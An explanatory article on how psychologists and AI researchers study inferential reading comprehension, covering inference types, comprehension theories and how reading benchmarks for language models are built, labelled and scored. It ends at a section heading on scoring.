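# How large language models are tested on inferential reading comprehension, and what the tests measure

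## What is an inference in reading?

Inferential reading comprehension is the ability to work out what a text implies but does not say. Psychologists have studied it in human readers for about half a century, and AI researchers now test language models for it with much the same kinds of passages and questions. Even a very short story can leave a great deal to the reader:

> Mara set the table for two. At ten she blew out the candles and put one plate back in the cupboard. When the phone rang at last, she let it ring.

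Most readers can immediately say which plate Mara put back, why she put it back, how she feels when the phone rings, and what the story is about. It was the plate she had laid for a guest who never came, she is hurt or angry, and the story is about giving up on someone. None of this is explicit in the passage. The word "guest" does not appear, nor does any word for lateness, disappointment or anger. The closest clue to Mara's feelings is "at last", which suggests that she had wanted the phone to ring earlier. Readers infer the rest from what they already know, such as that ten is late for dinner and that a person who wants to talk usually picks up the phone.

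Some of these answers are more certain than others. The absent guest is close to certain, and hurt and anger are both defensible. A reader could also take Mara for a widow who laid a second place out of habit. That reader would have some trouble explaining the phone call but would not contradict any sentence in the passage.

"At what time did Mara blow out the candles?" is a literal question, because the text states the answer. The four questions above are inferential, because the text implies their answers without stating them. *A hierarchical taxonomy for classifying hardness of inference tasks* (Gleize and Grau, 2014) defines an inference in machine reading as any unstated information that one can reasonably deduce from a text. Reasonable deduction is a looser standard than proof. Walter Kintsch and Katherine Rawson remark in *Comprehension* that most inferences in reading have nothing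 to do with what logicians mean by the word. No rule of logic, for example, leads from a plate in a cupboard to the conclusion that a guest stayed away.

### Bridges, elaborations and coherence

Some inferences are necessary for a text to make sense, and others only add to it. In an example from *Retrieving text inferences* (Singer and Remillard, 2004), Valerie leaves early for a birthday party and then spends an hour shopping at the mall. To connect the two events, a reader has to infer that she was buying a present. This is a bridging inference, which ties one part of a text to an earlier part. If the text didn't mention the shopping, the present would still be a sensible guess, but it would be an elaborative inference because nothing in the text would depend on it. In Mara's story, the missing guest is a bridging inference because it connects the plate's return to the cupboard with the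 table for two. Inferring that the guest was a lover, or that the food went cold, is elaborative.

Readers respond to bridging inferences almost as if they had read them. They answer questions about an implied idea, or read the relevant word aloud, about as fast as when the text states it, whereas elaborative inferences lag behind. Singer and Remillard doubted that equal speed meant equal memory. They had students read sentences that either stated an idea ("The mailman delivered the letter in the rain") or left it implied by dropping the mailman, then read out a list of other words, then take a recognition test. Under "inclusion" instructions students called a word old if they had met it in the sentences or the list; under "exclusion" instructions, only if it came from the list. Let *c* be the probability that a student consciously recollects a word from the sentences, and *a* the probability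 that an unrecollected word still feels familiar enough to call old. Leaving guesses aside, the rates at which students call sentence words old are:

- inclusion: *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*
- exclusion: (1 − *c*)*a*

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives *c*. Recollection was consistently higher for stated ideas than for implied ones, and familiarity contributed almost nothing to recognizing implied ones. The researchers concluded that even bridging inferences leave a different and weaker record in memory than stated ideas.

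Inferences can also be divided into knowledge-based and text-based, according to where their material comes from. Kintsch and Rawson give the example of Fred, who parks the car and locks the door. Readers infer that the door belongs to the car because they know that cars have doors, so the inference is knowledge-based. In a text-based inference, the reader only combines what the text supplies. For example, if Fred is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Tim, then Fred is taller than Tim. Purely text-based inferences are rarer than one might expect. Inferring that one plate is still on Mara's table takes subtraction, but also the knowledge that a table for two has two plates on it.

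Inferences also differ in how far apart the connected pieces of text are. *Discourse Comprehension* (Graesser, Millis and Zwaan, 1997) distinguishes local from global coherence. A reader achieves local coherence by connecting a new statement to the previous sentence or to whatever is still in working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Global coherence requires a connection to the overall structure of the text or to something much earlier that has left working memory. Matching "she" to Mara is local. Seeing the unanswered phone as the end of a story that began with a table for two is closer to global, although three sentences are few enough to keep in working memory. In ROAR, a reading assessment from Stanford University, "global coherence" instead refers to connections between the text and the reader's own knowledge, which would make nearly all the interesting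 inferences about Mara global. Results about "global inferences" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the term was defined.

### Kintsch's three levels

Most psychologists who study reading describe a reader's mental representation of a text using three levels, which Teun van Dijk and Kintsch set out in 1983. The lowest is the surface code, the exact words and syntax. Readers normally keep this only for the clause they have just read. A day later, few could say whether they had read that Mara "put one plate back" or "returned one plate".

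Above it is the textbase, the meaning of the sentences with the wording stripped away. Psychologists write it as a list of propositions, each with a predicate and the things it applies to. For Mara's story it comes out roughly like this:

- set (who: Mara; what: table; for: two)
- blow out (who: Mara; what: candles; when: ten)
- put back (who: Mara; what: one plate; where: cupboard)
- ring (what: phone)
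- let (who: Mara; what: the phone's ringing)

Compiling the list already takes some small inferences, since the reader has to identify "she" as Mara and "it" as the phone.

The third level is the situation model, the reader's mental representation of the events themselves. In this story, it includes a room in the evening, an expected person, a wait, and a decision not to answer. A reader with a perfect textbase and no situation model could recite the story and say when the candles went out, but could not say why the plate went back. Kintsch and Rawson give the example of a text on the heart. Someone who has only the textbase can report that a passage is about valves, but cannot make correct inferences about how the heart works. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) note that many researchers equate understanding a text with building a coherent situation model. On that view, inferential questions are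 the ones that test understanding.

It is less settled whether the levels are separate in the mind. Some researchers dispute the textbase, arguing that words and syntax act as direct instructions for building the situation model. The evidence for separation is reasonably good, though. In one method, people read a text and then judge whether they saw each of four kinds of sentence: an original, a paraphrase, a plausible inference and a falsehood. The gap between their responses to originals and paraphrases measures memory for wording, the gap between paraphrases and inferences measures the textbase, and the gap between inferences and falsehoods measures the situation model. Memory for wording fades quickly, the textbase more slowly, and the situation model very slowly.

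An experiment by McNamara and colleagues, which Graesser and colleagues review, separated the two upper levels. Students read about the heart in either a version with headings and explicit connecting words or one with gaps. Students who knew little about the heart did better on every measure with the explicit version. Those who knew a lot recalled slightly more from the explicit version but did worse on questions that required reasoning. Graesser and colleagues suggest that a smooth text can give knowledgeable readers an illusion of having understood it, while gaps make them work. Because recall and inference scores can move in opposite directions, a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

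### Which inferences readers draw unprompted

A reader could infer endless details about Mara's evening, from the menu to the guest's excuse. Nobody infers all of them, because working memory is limited and people read too quickly to complete the slower inferences. Psychologists have argued about which inferences readers draw as they read, with no question or special purpose to prompt them.

Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff (1992) proposed a minimalist hypothesis, under which readers routinely draw only the inferences that local coherence requires and those that rest on information they can reach quickly and easily. According to Tapiero, this means that readers work to establish global coherence only when local coherence fails. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994) proposed a constructionist theory instead, in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*. They sorted the possible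 inferences into thirteen classes and argued that readers "search after meaning", trying to make the text cohere both locally and globally and to explain why things happen in it. On this theory, readers routinely infer causes and characters' goals because these answer "why" questions.

Graesser and colleagues compare the two positions on a fairy tale in which a dragon drags off a girl, and a hero fights it.

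| Possible inference | Minimalist prediction | Constructionist prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The hero wanted to rescue the girl (goal) | No | Yes |
| The girl was frightened (prior cause) | Perhaps | Yes |
| The hero threw a spear (how he fought) | No | No |
| The hero married the girl (consequence) | No | No |
| The dragon has scales (property) | No | No |

The theories agree on more than the debate between them suggests. Constructionists think readers don't infer the wedding, because their predictions about a plot are mostly wrong and making them would waste effort. Constructionists do think readers infer a few consequences, including characters' emotional reactions.

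Researchers on both sides mostly relied on two kinds of measurement, the simpler of which is reading time. In experiments by Albrecht, O'Brien and others, a story describes a character as a vegetarian and, much later, has the character eat a hamburger. Readers slow down at the hamburger even when nothing nearby clashes with it, which they would have no reason to do if they connected only neighbouring sentences. Reading times can also reveal a specific inference. *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* (Joseph, Wonnacott and Nation, 2021) describes a study by O'Brien and colleagues in which a mugger stabs a woman with his "weapon" and then throws "the knife" into the bushes. Readers took no longer over "knife" than readers whose version had mentioned a knife from the start, so they had apparently worked out what the weapon was. Readers did slow down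 in a story with a weaker hint, where the "large stone" in a ring turned out to be a diamond.

The other measurement is the word probe. The experimenter interrupts the reader and shows a single word, such as "rescue" after the sentence about the hero, and the reader says it aloud as fast as possible or decides whether it is a real word. If people respond faster to the word after the story than after an unrelated text, the idea was presumably active in their minds. Word probes supported the constructionists' central claim, because readers respond faster to words for characters' overall goals than to words for the details of how they act, and faster to words for causes than to words for consequences. However, according to *Superordinate Goal Inferences*, a later study from the same line of work, the earlier evidence for goals came from experiments with a long delay between sentence and probe,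 which gave readers time to think.

The evidence on inferences about events that have not yet happened seems closer to the minimalist view. McDaniel, Schmalhofer and Keefe (2001), in *What is minimal about predictive inferences?*, report the usual pattern: readers respond faster to a word for a highly predictable event straight after the sentence that implies it, but not after reading one more sentence. This suggests that the idea comes to mind only briefly. Readers may also infer something vaguer than experimenters have in mind. McKoon and Ratcliff had suggested in earlier work that someone who reads about an actress falling from the fourteenth storey may register only that something bad happened.

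Neither side won outright, partly because the minimalist position is hard to pin down. Almost any inference a reader turns out to have made can count as resting on "easily available" information. *Minimalism versus constructionism*, a 1992 reply to McKoon and Ratcliff, therefore calls their theory a hedged and less testable version of an older one. Its better objection is that local coherence often depends on the kind of processing constructionists describe. In Mara's story, for example, a reader has to work out why she put the plate away even to connect the second sentence to the first. Graesser and colleagues suspect that each theory is right under some conditions. Minimalism probably describes people who read fast, know little about the subject or face a disjointed text, and constructionism those who read at leisure, for pleasure or to master the material. On that account, most readers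 will infer Mara's missing guest, and unhurried readers will infer her feelings as well. Whether they will also infer the theme is unclear, since very few experiments had looked at themes when Graesser and colleagues wrote.

### Why the dispute matters for testing

Reading times and probes are on-line measures, taken while a person reads. Ordinary comprehension tests are off-line, because the reader answers questions after finishing the passage. Kintsch and Rawson point out that readers may reconstruct off-line answers at the time of the test. They say that many readers of the sentence about Fred, Mary and Tim will not bother to compare Fred with Tim "unless asked to do so". A reader who makes the inference only when asked can answer just as correctly as one who made it while reading.

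Joseph and colleagues tracked the eye movements of children aged 8 to 13 as they read, placing the question before the passage in some cases and after it in others. The children drew local inferences as they read, but the evidence for global ones was less clear. Seeing the question first changed their reading times a great deal, but it made no difference to global comprehension in one experiment and harmed it in the other. The researchers concluded that children infer spontaneously only when they need the inference to make sense of the text. In a study by van den Broek and colleagues, questions in the middle of a passage improved the answers of adolescents and adults but hindered the youngest readers, who were ten.

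A correct answer to "How does Mara feel?" is therefore good evidence that a reader can work out her feelings when asked, but weak evidence that the reader had already thought about them. On-line measures come closer to unprompted reading, but probes interrupt people and may push them into shallow reading. A fast response may also reflect an idea that was active only briefly and never became part of what the reader remembers. Psychologists usually want both kinds of evidence before they accept a claim about inference.

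A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. To test its reading, testers give it a passage and a question, sometimes with a list of candidate answers, and score what it writes or picks against an answer key.

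## What types of inference are there, and can people tell them apart?

The thirteen classes of inference behind the constructionist theory are still a common starting point for people who design reading tests. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Advantages of ChatGPTs and Human Readers in Reasoning*, summarize the definitions. For Mara's story, the classes come out roughly like this:

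| Class | What the reader supplies | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | What a word refers back to | "It" in "let it ring" is the phone | Referential |
| Causal antecedent | What led to an event | Mara put the plate back because her guest hadn't come | Causal |
| Causal consequence | What an event will lead to | The caller will hang up | Causal |
| Instrument | What someone used | Mara lifted the plate with her hands | – |
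| Instantiation of a noun category | A specific case of a general noun | The plate is a dinner plate | – |
| Superordinate goal | The aim behind an action | Mara set the table because she wanted to eat with someone | Causal |
| Subordinate goal or action | How someone carried out an action | Mara opened the cupboard door | – |
| State | An ongoing fact about a person, thing or place | The phone is within earshot of the table | – |
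| Thematic | The main point or moral | The story is about giving up on someone | Thematic |
| Emotion of reader | What the reader feels | The reader pities Mara | Emotional |
| Author's intent or attitude | Why the author wrote something | The author sides with Mara | – |
| Case structure role | The part a noun plays in an event | The cupboard is where the plate goes | – |
| Character's emotional reaction | What a character feels | Mara is hurt | Emotional |

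The table groups goals with causes because the two overlap. Mara's wish to eat with someone is a goal, but it also led her to set the table, so two careful people could classify the same inference differently. The list also has no class for commonsense inference, which Zhou and colleagues tested alongside emotional and causal inference. They first describe all three as text-based, but later describe emotional inference as knowledge-based.

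Themes leave the most room for dispute. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso illustrated their classes of inference with a short tale called "How Leisure Came", and gave its theme as "haste makes waste". In *Comments on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019), a set of course slides from Vanderbilt University, one student did not find that moral compelling, and another asked whether differences between readers' inferences are wrong or "simply different". Two students' remarks are weak evidence, but anyone who writes an answer key for themes has to decide whether a different answer is wrong.

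### The schemes used in schools

Teachers usually work with far fewer types. In 1978 Pearson and Johnson proposed sorting questions by where the answer comes from, and ROAR-Inference, a test for schoolchildren, uses their scheme. An answer is text-explicit if the passage states it and the grammar ties it to the question. For example, a passage says that Peri beetles turn green when they see other Peri beetles, and the question asks what happens when one beetle sees another. An answer is text-implicit if it is in the passage but the reader has to make the connection. For example, a passage says that a team won a championship and that its coach then shared her trophy with the team, and the question asks why she shared it. An answer is script-implicit if the reader also needs background knowledge, such as that social animals tend to engage with people. In this scheme text-explicit questions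 are literal, and the rest are inferential.

Text-implicit and script-implicit inferences are hard to tell apart. "Because the team won" is in the coach passage, but a reader must know how teams behave to see why winning explains the sharing. In a separate account of the theory behind the test, ROAR's designers say that readers of a nearly identical coach story draw on a "team schema", meaning general knowledge about teams.

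Blum, Mason and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling question-answer relations*, avoided part of the problem by sorting answers instead of questions. They asked 72 primary-grade children open-ended questions about comic strips and classified each response as text-implicit, script-implicit or a combination of the two. Two children can then get different labels for the same question if one reasons from the pictures and the other from experience. The categories behaved as ordered levels, and older children tended to be at higher levels.

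ROAR-Inference also sorts its questions by subject. Logical questions ask why or how something happened, informational questions ask who, what, where or when, and evaluative questions ask about themes, lessons and values. All the evaluative questions are inferential, but the other two kinds can be literal. The beetle question is both informational and literal. The passages average only 44 words so that a child's memory for text affects the score as little as possible.

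The wrong options in ROAR-Inference are designed to show how a child went wrong. Each question has one correct answer and two distractors, one that uses a detail from the passage that doesn't answer the question and one that sounds plausible but has no support in the passage. In one item, dolphins like the company of dolphins and other animals, and a photographer named Tory gets great photos of them even when only one dolphin is around. The child has to choose the reason Tory can do this. The correct answer is "Because dolphins are social animals". A child who picks "Because dolphins enjoy being around other dolphins" has found a relevant detail but has not connected it to the photos. A child who picks "Because Tory enjoys being around dolphins" has supposedly guessed from general knowledge.

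Teachers can use the pattern of errors to see whether a child reads carelessly or hardly uses the passage. Individual items don't always distinguish these problems. The dolphin passage also mentions that Tory loves how much the dolphins engage with her group, so a child could choose the "guess" based on the text. An item about a man named Ade, who shares his yam harvest with his village, distinguishes them better. It asks what Ade learned, and the correct answer is that sharing brings joy. One distractor is how to harvest the most yams, a subject the passage mentions, and the other is how to raise animals, which it doesn't mention.

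### The schemes used in AI datasets

FairytaleQA is a set of 10,580 questions about 278 fairy tales, written for readers from kindergarten to eighth grade. For *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them* (Xu, Ritchie and colleagues, 2022), five people with degrees in education, psychology or cognitive science wrote the questions and labeled each with one of seven narrative elements. Character questions ask who someone is or what they are like, setting questions ask where or when something happens, and action questions ask what someone does. Feeling questions ask about emotions, and causal questions ask why something happened. Outcome questions ask what an event led to, and prediction questions ask what is going to happen. Each question is also labeled explicit or implicit, and about three quarters are explicit.

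The researchers tested BART, a language model from 2019, after training it further on part of the dataset. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. For the human baseline they compared one person's answers with another's. The results on the test stories were:

| Narrative element | Share of all questions | BART | Human baseline |
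|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 11.1% | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Setting | 6.0% | 0.696 | 0.755 |
| Action | 31.6% | 0.608 | 0.710 |
| Feeling | 9.7% | 0.508 | 0.533 |
| Causal relationship | 27.8% | 0.432 | 0.589 |
| Outcome resolution | 9.3% | 0.486 | 0.574 |
| Prediction | 4.6% | 0.300 | 0.366 |

BART and the human readers both scored much lower on implicit questions (0.286 and 0.330) than on explicit ones (0.620 and 0.750). Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the inference that implicit questions require, but the scoring method probably explains some of it. In one story a princess grows horns, and the answer key accepts "upset", "angry" or "horrified" for how she feels. Two readers who choose different words from that list agree about the princess, but their answers score zero when compared with each other.

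The gaps between types also vary from one set of stories to another. On the validation stories, BART beat the human baseline on feelings by 0.517 to 0.453. The researchers explained this by saying that the tales tend to state feelings outright, but the advantage disappeared on the test stories. The human lead on prediction was 0.23 on the validation stories and only 0.07 on the test stories. The test score for prediction is based on about 46 of the 1,007 questions.

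QuAIL, introduced in *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020), covers more kinds of text. It has 800 passages of 300 to 350 words from fiction, news, blogs and personal stories, and about 15,000 multiple-choice questions of nine types. Three types can be answered from the passage: facts, the order of events and the identity of characters. Five also need world knowledge: causes, the properties of people and things, characters' beliefs, the state of affairs after the story, and how long events last. Questions of the ninth type are unanswerable, and their correct option is "not enough information to answer the question", which also appears as a wrong option in the other eight types.

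BERT, a language model from 2018, was the best of the systems Rogers and colleagues tested, with 55.9% of its answers right against a chance level of 25%. It did best on causes (67.1%) and durations (63.8%) and worst on the identity of characters (46.2%), although the passage should make clear who a character is. The researchers concluded that BERT had picked up world knowledge from the text it was trained on. On factual questions it scored 55.8%, below the 57.5% of a program that only measures how strongly the words of a question and an option are associated in the passage. These results are very old for language models. UMass Lowell's *QuAIL* page has a leaderboard with scores by type, but its maintainers last updated it in June 2021.

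*MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the newest of the three, divides thirteen skills into three groups. Context comprehension covers understanding facts about entities, relations and events, and sticking to a passage even when it contradicts common knowledge, contradicts itself or lacks the answer. External knowledge covers commonsense, world and specialist knowledge. Reasoning covers logic, arithmetic, chains of several steps, and time. The 2,103 questions come from eleven older datasets, and the researchers kept a question only if at least one of three small language models got it wrong.

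That filter lowers scores, so even the best of 28 models, Qwen-max, scored only 59.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 90.9% on facts about entities but 12.0% when the passage contradicted common knowledge. Much smaller models did better on those contradictory passages, and Mistral-7B scored 52.0%. Differences between skills are hard to interpret because the questions for most skills come from separate datasets. A low score could reflect the skill, or just the passages and format of that dataset.

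### Mara's four questions under three schemes

The four questions about Mara show how differently these schemes divide up the same inferences. Filing them requires some judgement, and the most natural labels are probably these:

| Question | ROAR-Inference | FairytaleQA | QuAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which plate did Mara put back? | Informational | Action, implicit | Factual or unanswerable |
| Why did she put it back? | Logical | Causal relationship, implicit | Causality |
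| How does she feel when the phone rings? | Logical or evaluative | Feeling, implicit | Belief state |
| What is the story about? | Evaluative | No type | No type |

Only the second question has the same type in all three schemes, as a question about a cause. FairytaleQA has a separate type for feelings, but in QuAIL they have to go under beliefs, as in its sample question about who was "concerned" for his companions. ROAR-Inference has no obvious place for them, since "how" questions are logical but questions about what events reveal about a person are evaluative. Neither FairytaleQA nor QuAIL has a type for themes, so a perfect score on either would not show whether a model can identify a theme.

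The first question leads to a more serious disagreement. The guest is only implied, so a strict QuAIL writer could mark "not enough information" as correct, while a more lenient one would accept "the guest's plate". Whether the question is text-implicit or script-implicit also depends on which answer the writer had in mind. "One of the two she had laid" comes from the text, but "the one for the guest who didn't come" requires knowledge about dinners.

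### How consistently people apply the types

Disagreement between schemes would matter less if people could apply a single scheme consistently, but the evidence from QuAIL on whether they can is mixed. Rogers and colleagues paid crowd workers to write questions of each type. To catch mistakes, the researchers either had computer science students edit the questions or used an online form that checked for keywords, such as "before" or "after" in a question about the order of events. They then examined 180 questions from each method and found the wrong type on 11.7% of those the students had edited and 6.7% of those the form had checked.

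Some of the errors were systematic. The researchers had asked for questions about what a pronoun refers to, but about a quarter of the questions they received were factual "who" questions, so they renamed the type "character identity". In the student-edited sample, a quarter of the questions labelled as property questions were really about causes. Other questions, such as those asking what a character believed at a particular time, fitted two types equally well, and the researchers kept the writer's original label.

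Readers had more trouble telling what a text implies from what it leaves open. Two volunteers answered 180 QuAIL questions, and Rogers and colleagues measured their agreement with the answer key using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With all nine question types mixed together, alpha for unanswerable questions was only 0.25. When the researchers removed the questions that need world knowledge, it rose to 0.83. The volunteers seem to have been treating world-knowledge questions as unanswerable too, because they were unwilling to guess. Whether Mara's guest counts as implied could therefore depend on the other questions in the test.

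FairytaleQA's labels have had less scrutiny. Two annotators checked every question and an expert checked a tenth of them, but Xu and colleagues did not report a standard agreement statistic. They argue that such statistics mislead when annotators are free to word their questions differently. That is a good reason not to compare the wording, but two people could still have independently assigned one of the seven labels to each finished question.

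The explicit and implicit labels also don't correspond exactly to literal and inferential questions. Explicit means that the answer is a stretch of words from the story, while implicit covers both rewording and inference. One question labelled implicit asks what happened when a prince broke open a crow's egg. The story says that he found a beautiful little palace, so the question is practically literal. Another question, about who a mysterious doctor will turn out to be, is labelled explicit because "the lad" appears in the story, but the reader has to infer that the doctor is the lad in disguise.

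The most careful test of whether people can tell types apart comes from Ma, Flor and Wang (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*. They concentrated on bridging inferences and divided them into four types:

- A pronominal question asks directly what a pronoun refers to, as in "To whom does 'he' refer?"
- Pronominal bridging uses a pronoun to connect sentences. If ships have carried passengers since prehistoric times and "that is the first kind of public transportation", a reader can say what the first kind was.
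- Text-connecting joins two stated ideas, usually through noun phrases. Public transportation is good for the environment, more people in one vehicle means fewer cars, and fewer cars make less pollution.
- Gap-filling adds general knowledge. A passage about white pizza says that it has no tomato sauce, and the reader works out where the name comes from.

Two of the researchers independently sorted 192 expert-written multiple-choice questions from a reading test for grades 3 to 12. Besides the four bridging types they could choose literal, vocabulary or "other". They agreed on 86% of the questions. Some of that agreement would have come about by luck, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

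κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each person assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two coders' kappa was 0.83, which implies that *p*ₑ was about 18%. This is high agreement for such subtle categories, but the coders had helped devise the categories and write the guidelines, so ordinary teachers might not do as well.

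By their count, 51% of the questions needed a bridging inference. Pronominal bridging made up 24% of the whole test, text-connecting 10%, gap-filling 9% and pronominal questions 8%. Almost half of a professional reading comprehension test therefore consisted of literal, vocabulary and other questions that needed no bridging inference.

### When a model writes the labels

Ma, Flor and Wang then asked GPT-4o to write new questions of three of the four types, leaving out the simple pronominal one. They gave it step-by-step instructions, worked examples and ten new passages adapted from Simple English Wikipedia. In half of the conditions, they also told it to explain its reasoning. Three of the researchers judged all 357 questions it produced. They rated 93.8% as good enough for classroom use, but only 42.6% as matching the requested type.

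With the most successful prompt, 60% of the gap-filling questions were of the requested type, as were 53.3% of the pronominal bridging questions and 24.1% of the text-connecting ones. The researchers had also found text-connecting questions the hardest to write. With the same prompt, 34.8% of all the questions were literal or nearly so. When GPT-4o explained its choices, the explanation was adequate for only 37.2% of the questions. For example, it was asked to write a text-connecting question about doughnuts, which the passage says "are sold at doughnut shops, bakeries, or grocery stores". It asked where people can buy doughnuts and justified the type by saying that "doughnuts" and "doughnut shops" were linked thematically.

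People also found these questions harder to judge. In the first round, pairs of raters agreed 87–90% of the time about quality but only 69–70% of the time about whether the type was right. If each rater accepted about as many questions as the final verdict did, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.4. Agreement on type rose to 85–94% in a second round, in which raters reconsidered only the questions where they had been outvoted. The 42.6% figure is based on those revised judgements, so it is less exact than it looks. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, and newer models may follow instructions about type much better.

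Even so, the mismatch points to a risk for any benchmark that asks a model to write questions of a given type and then uses the requested type as the label. Suppose a benchmark has 100 "text-connecting" questions, of which only 24 actually are. A model that gets 50% of those 24 right and 90% of the others would score about 80%, and readers would conclude that it is good at text-connecting questions when it gets half of them wrong. Checking the overall mix of types would not reveal the problem, because the mix in GPT-4o's questions closely resembled the mix in the expert-written test even though most of the individual labels were wrong.

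Some of MRCEval's questions may be faulty. GPT-4o wrote the ones on relations and events, because the source datasets had no questions of their own, and Ma, Peng and colleagues relied on automated filtering instead of a careful manual check. All 28 models scored between 30.9% and 40.9% on relations, compared with 57.5% to 90.9% on entities. Relations may be hard for every model, but faulty questions would produce the same pattern. Keeping only questions that a small model gets wrong would tend to favour faulty ones. The published counts are also doubtful, since the paper lists 24 relation questions and no number of correct answers out of 24 gives 30.9%.

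Labels can also be unreliable when researchers use them to steer a model. *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (2025) describes using six of FairytaleQA's seven elements to steer question writing, and lists typical openings such as "Why" for causal questions and "Where" for settings. But a question can begin with "Why" without requiring an inference. If a story says that two mice ran in because a cat was chasing them, "Why did the mice run in?" is a literal question with a causal label. FairytaleQA's second label, explicit or implicit, would identify that question as literal, but it would miss others, as the crow's egg example shows.

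Type labels are most trustworthy when someone who does not know which type the writer intended assigns them after reading the finished question, and a second person does the same for at least a sample. Of the datasets and tests above, only the 192 expert-written questions were labeled this way with a published kappa. Accurate labels alone cannot show whether scores on the different types are statistically distinct.

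## How is an inference test built and scored, and who decides the right answer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare models. Its makers choose passages, write questions and any wrong options the format needs, and have people check the items. Then they prompt a model and score its answers. Choices at every step affect the scores. For inferential questions, the hardest choice is which answer to count as right, because the passage doesn't state it.

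### Three formats

Three older datasets represent the three main formats. In Story Cloze the model chooses an ending, in Cosmos QA it chooses an answer, and in NarrativeQA it writes an answer.

In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) wanted to replace an earlier test on which programs did well by always guessing common events, such as somebody saying something. They paid crowd workers to write almost 50,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life. They removed the last sentence from 13,500 stories and asked workers to write a right ending and a wrong one for each. Each ending had to involve a character from the story and make sense on its own, so that nobody could reject the wrong one without reading the story. In one item, Karen's new roommate invites her to a concert, Karen happily agrees, and the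 show is thrilling. In the right ending they become good friends, and in the wrong one Karen hates her roommate.

Three more workers rated whether each story made sense with each ending. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept an item only if all three accepted the right ending and none accepted the wrong one, which left 3,742 items, or 28% of the original set. People score 100% on Story Cloze because of this filtering. The best program at the time scored 58.5%, compared with 51.3% for always choosing the first ending.

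For *Cosmos QA*, Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) took passages of 30 to 150 words from personal blogs. Crowd workers wrote questions that needed common sense to answer, for example about causes, effects or what would otherwise have happened. In one passage, a blogger describes how humbling it is to need help getting dressed every morning, and the question asks for a possible reason. The right answer, a physical disability, is not in the text. Workers also wrote three wrong answers for each question. The researchers advised them to use words from the passage in the wrong answers but not in the right ones, so that a model could not succeed by matching words.

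Three other workers then tried each question. A question passed if at least two chose the intended answer and all three found the item satisfactory, a looser rule than Story Cloze's. Some questions could be answered without the passage or without common sense. In 2,369 of these, the researchers replaced the right answer with "None of the above", making that the correct option. They also used the phrase as a distractor in 70% of the other questions, so that always choosing it would not earn a high score. The finished dataset has 35,588 questions. The human baseline of 94.0% is the majority-vote score of three workers on 200 of them, and a single reader would probably score slightly lower.

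*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) used whole books and film scripts, which average about 60,000 words. These were too long for crowd workers to read, so the workers wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia plot summaries of about 650 words. The researchers told them to imagine testing students who had read the full story but not the summary. A second person answered each question, so most of the 46,765 questions have two acceptable answers.

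| Dataset | Model's task | Items | Human baseline | Best model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze (2016) | Choose one of two endings | 3,742 | 100% | 58.5% |
| Cosmos QA (2019) | Choose one of four answers | 35,588 | 94.0% | 68.4% |
| NarrativeQA (2017), summaries | Write a short answer | 46,765 | 57.0 (ROUGE-L) | 36.3 (ROUGE-L) |

The NarrativeQA scores measure word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The human baseline scores one reference answer against the other, while a model's answer can match either, which slightly favours the models. When working from the full stories, the best neural model scored 14.0, barely above the 13.2 of a model that saw only the question.

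Models improved quickly on the two multiple-choice tests. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 87.7% on Story Cloze after seeing solved examples in its prompt. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie et al., 2021), the model Unicorn scored 91.8% on Cosmos QA, about two points below the human baseline. These scores leave little room for either test to separate newer models.

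NarrativeQA is harder to interpret, partly because it mixes literal and inferential questions. The answer appears word for word in the summary in 44% of cases. *TVShowGuess* (2022) reports that a human study in *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021) found that most of the dataset's questions concern explicit plot events and need little common sense.

NarrativeQA also contains mistakes. Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, found that 8 of the 177 books in its test set came with a summary of something else. They removed these books, along with plays and non-narrative works, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku look for and correct faults in the remaining 4,223 questions and answers. It changed 38% of them, though many of the changes were only rewordings. Two of the researchers checked a sample. They accepted about 95% of the corrections when Haiku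 had changed only the question or only the answer, but only 65% when it had changed both, so they dropped the items where both had changed. A model therefore helped decide the right answers in the cleaned-up dataset.

### Prompting the model

Researchers can report scores on the same dataset after giving their models quite different texts to read. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, includes NarrativeQA but uses only the summaries, not the full texts. In *NovelQA* (2024), Wang, Ning and colleagues asked 2,305 questions about 89 novels that average more than 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4 could take in only 128,000 tokens, so the researchers cut off the end of any novel that didn't fit, and some of the model's wrong answers may concern chapters it never received.

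Scores also depend on the instructions given to the model. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three sentences from stories, news articles and encyclopedia entries and asked 20 models to fill the gap. When given only the text, the models averaged 3.70 out of 5 for quality. A paragraph explaining the task raised the average to 3.80, but detailed instructions with worked examples lowered it to 3.64. One small model's score fell from 3.32 to 2.33 when the researchers added the examples. They suspect that examples draw a model's attention away from the story.

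### Turning answers into scores

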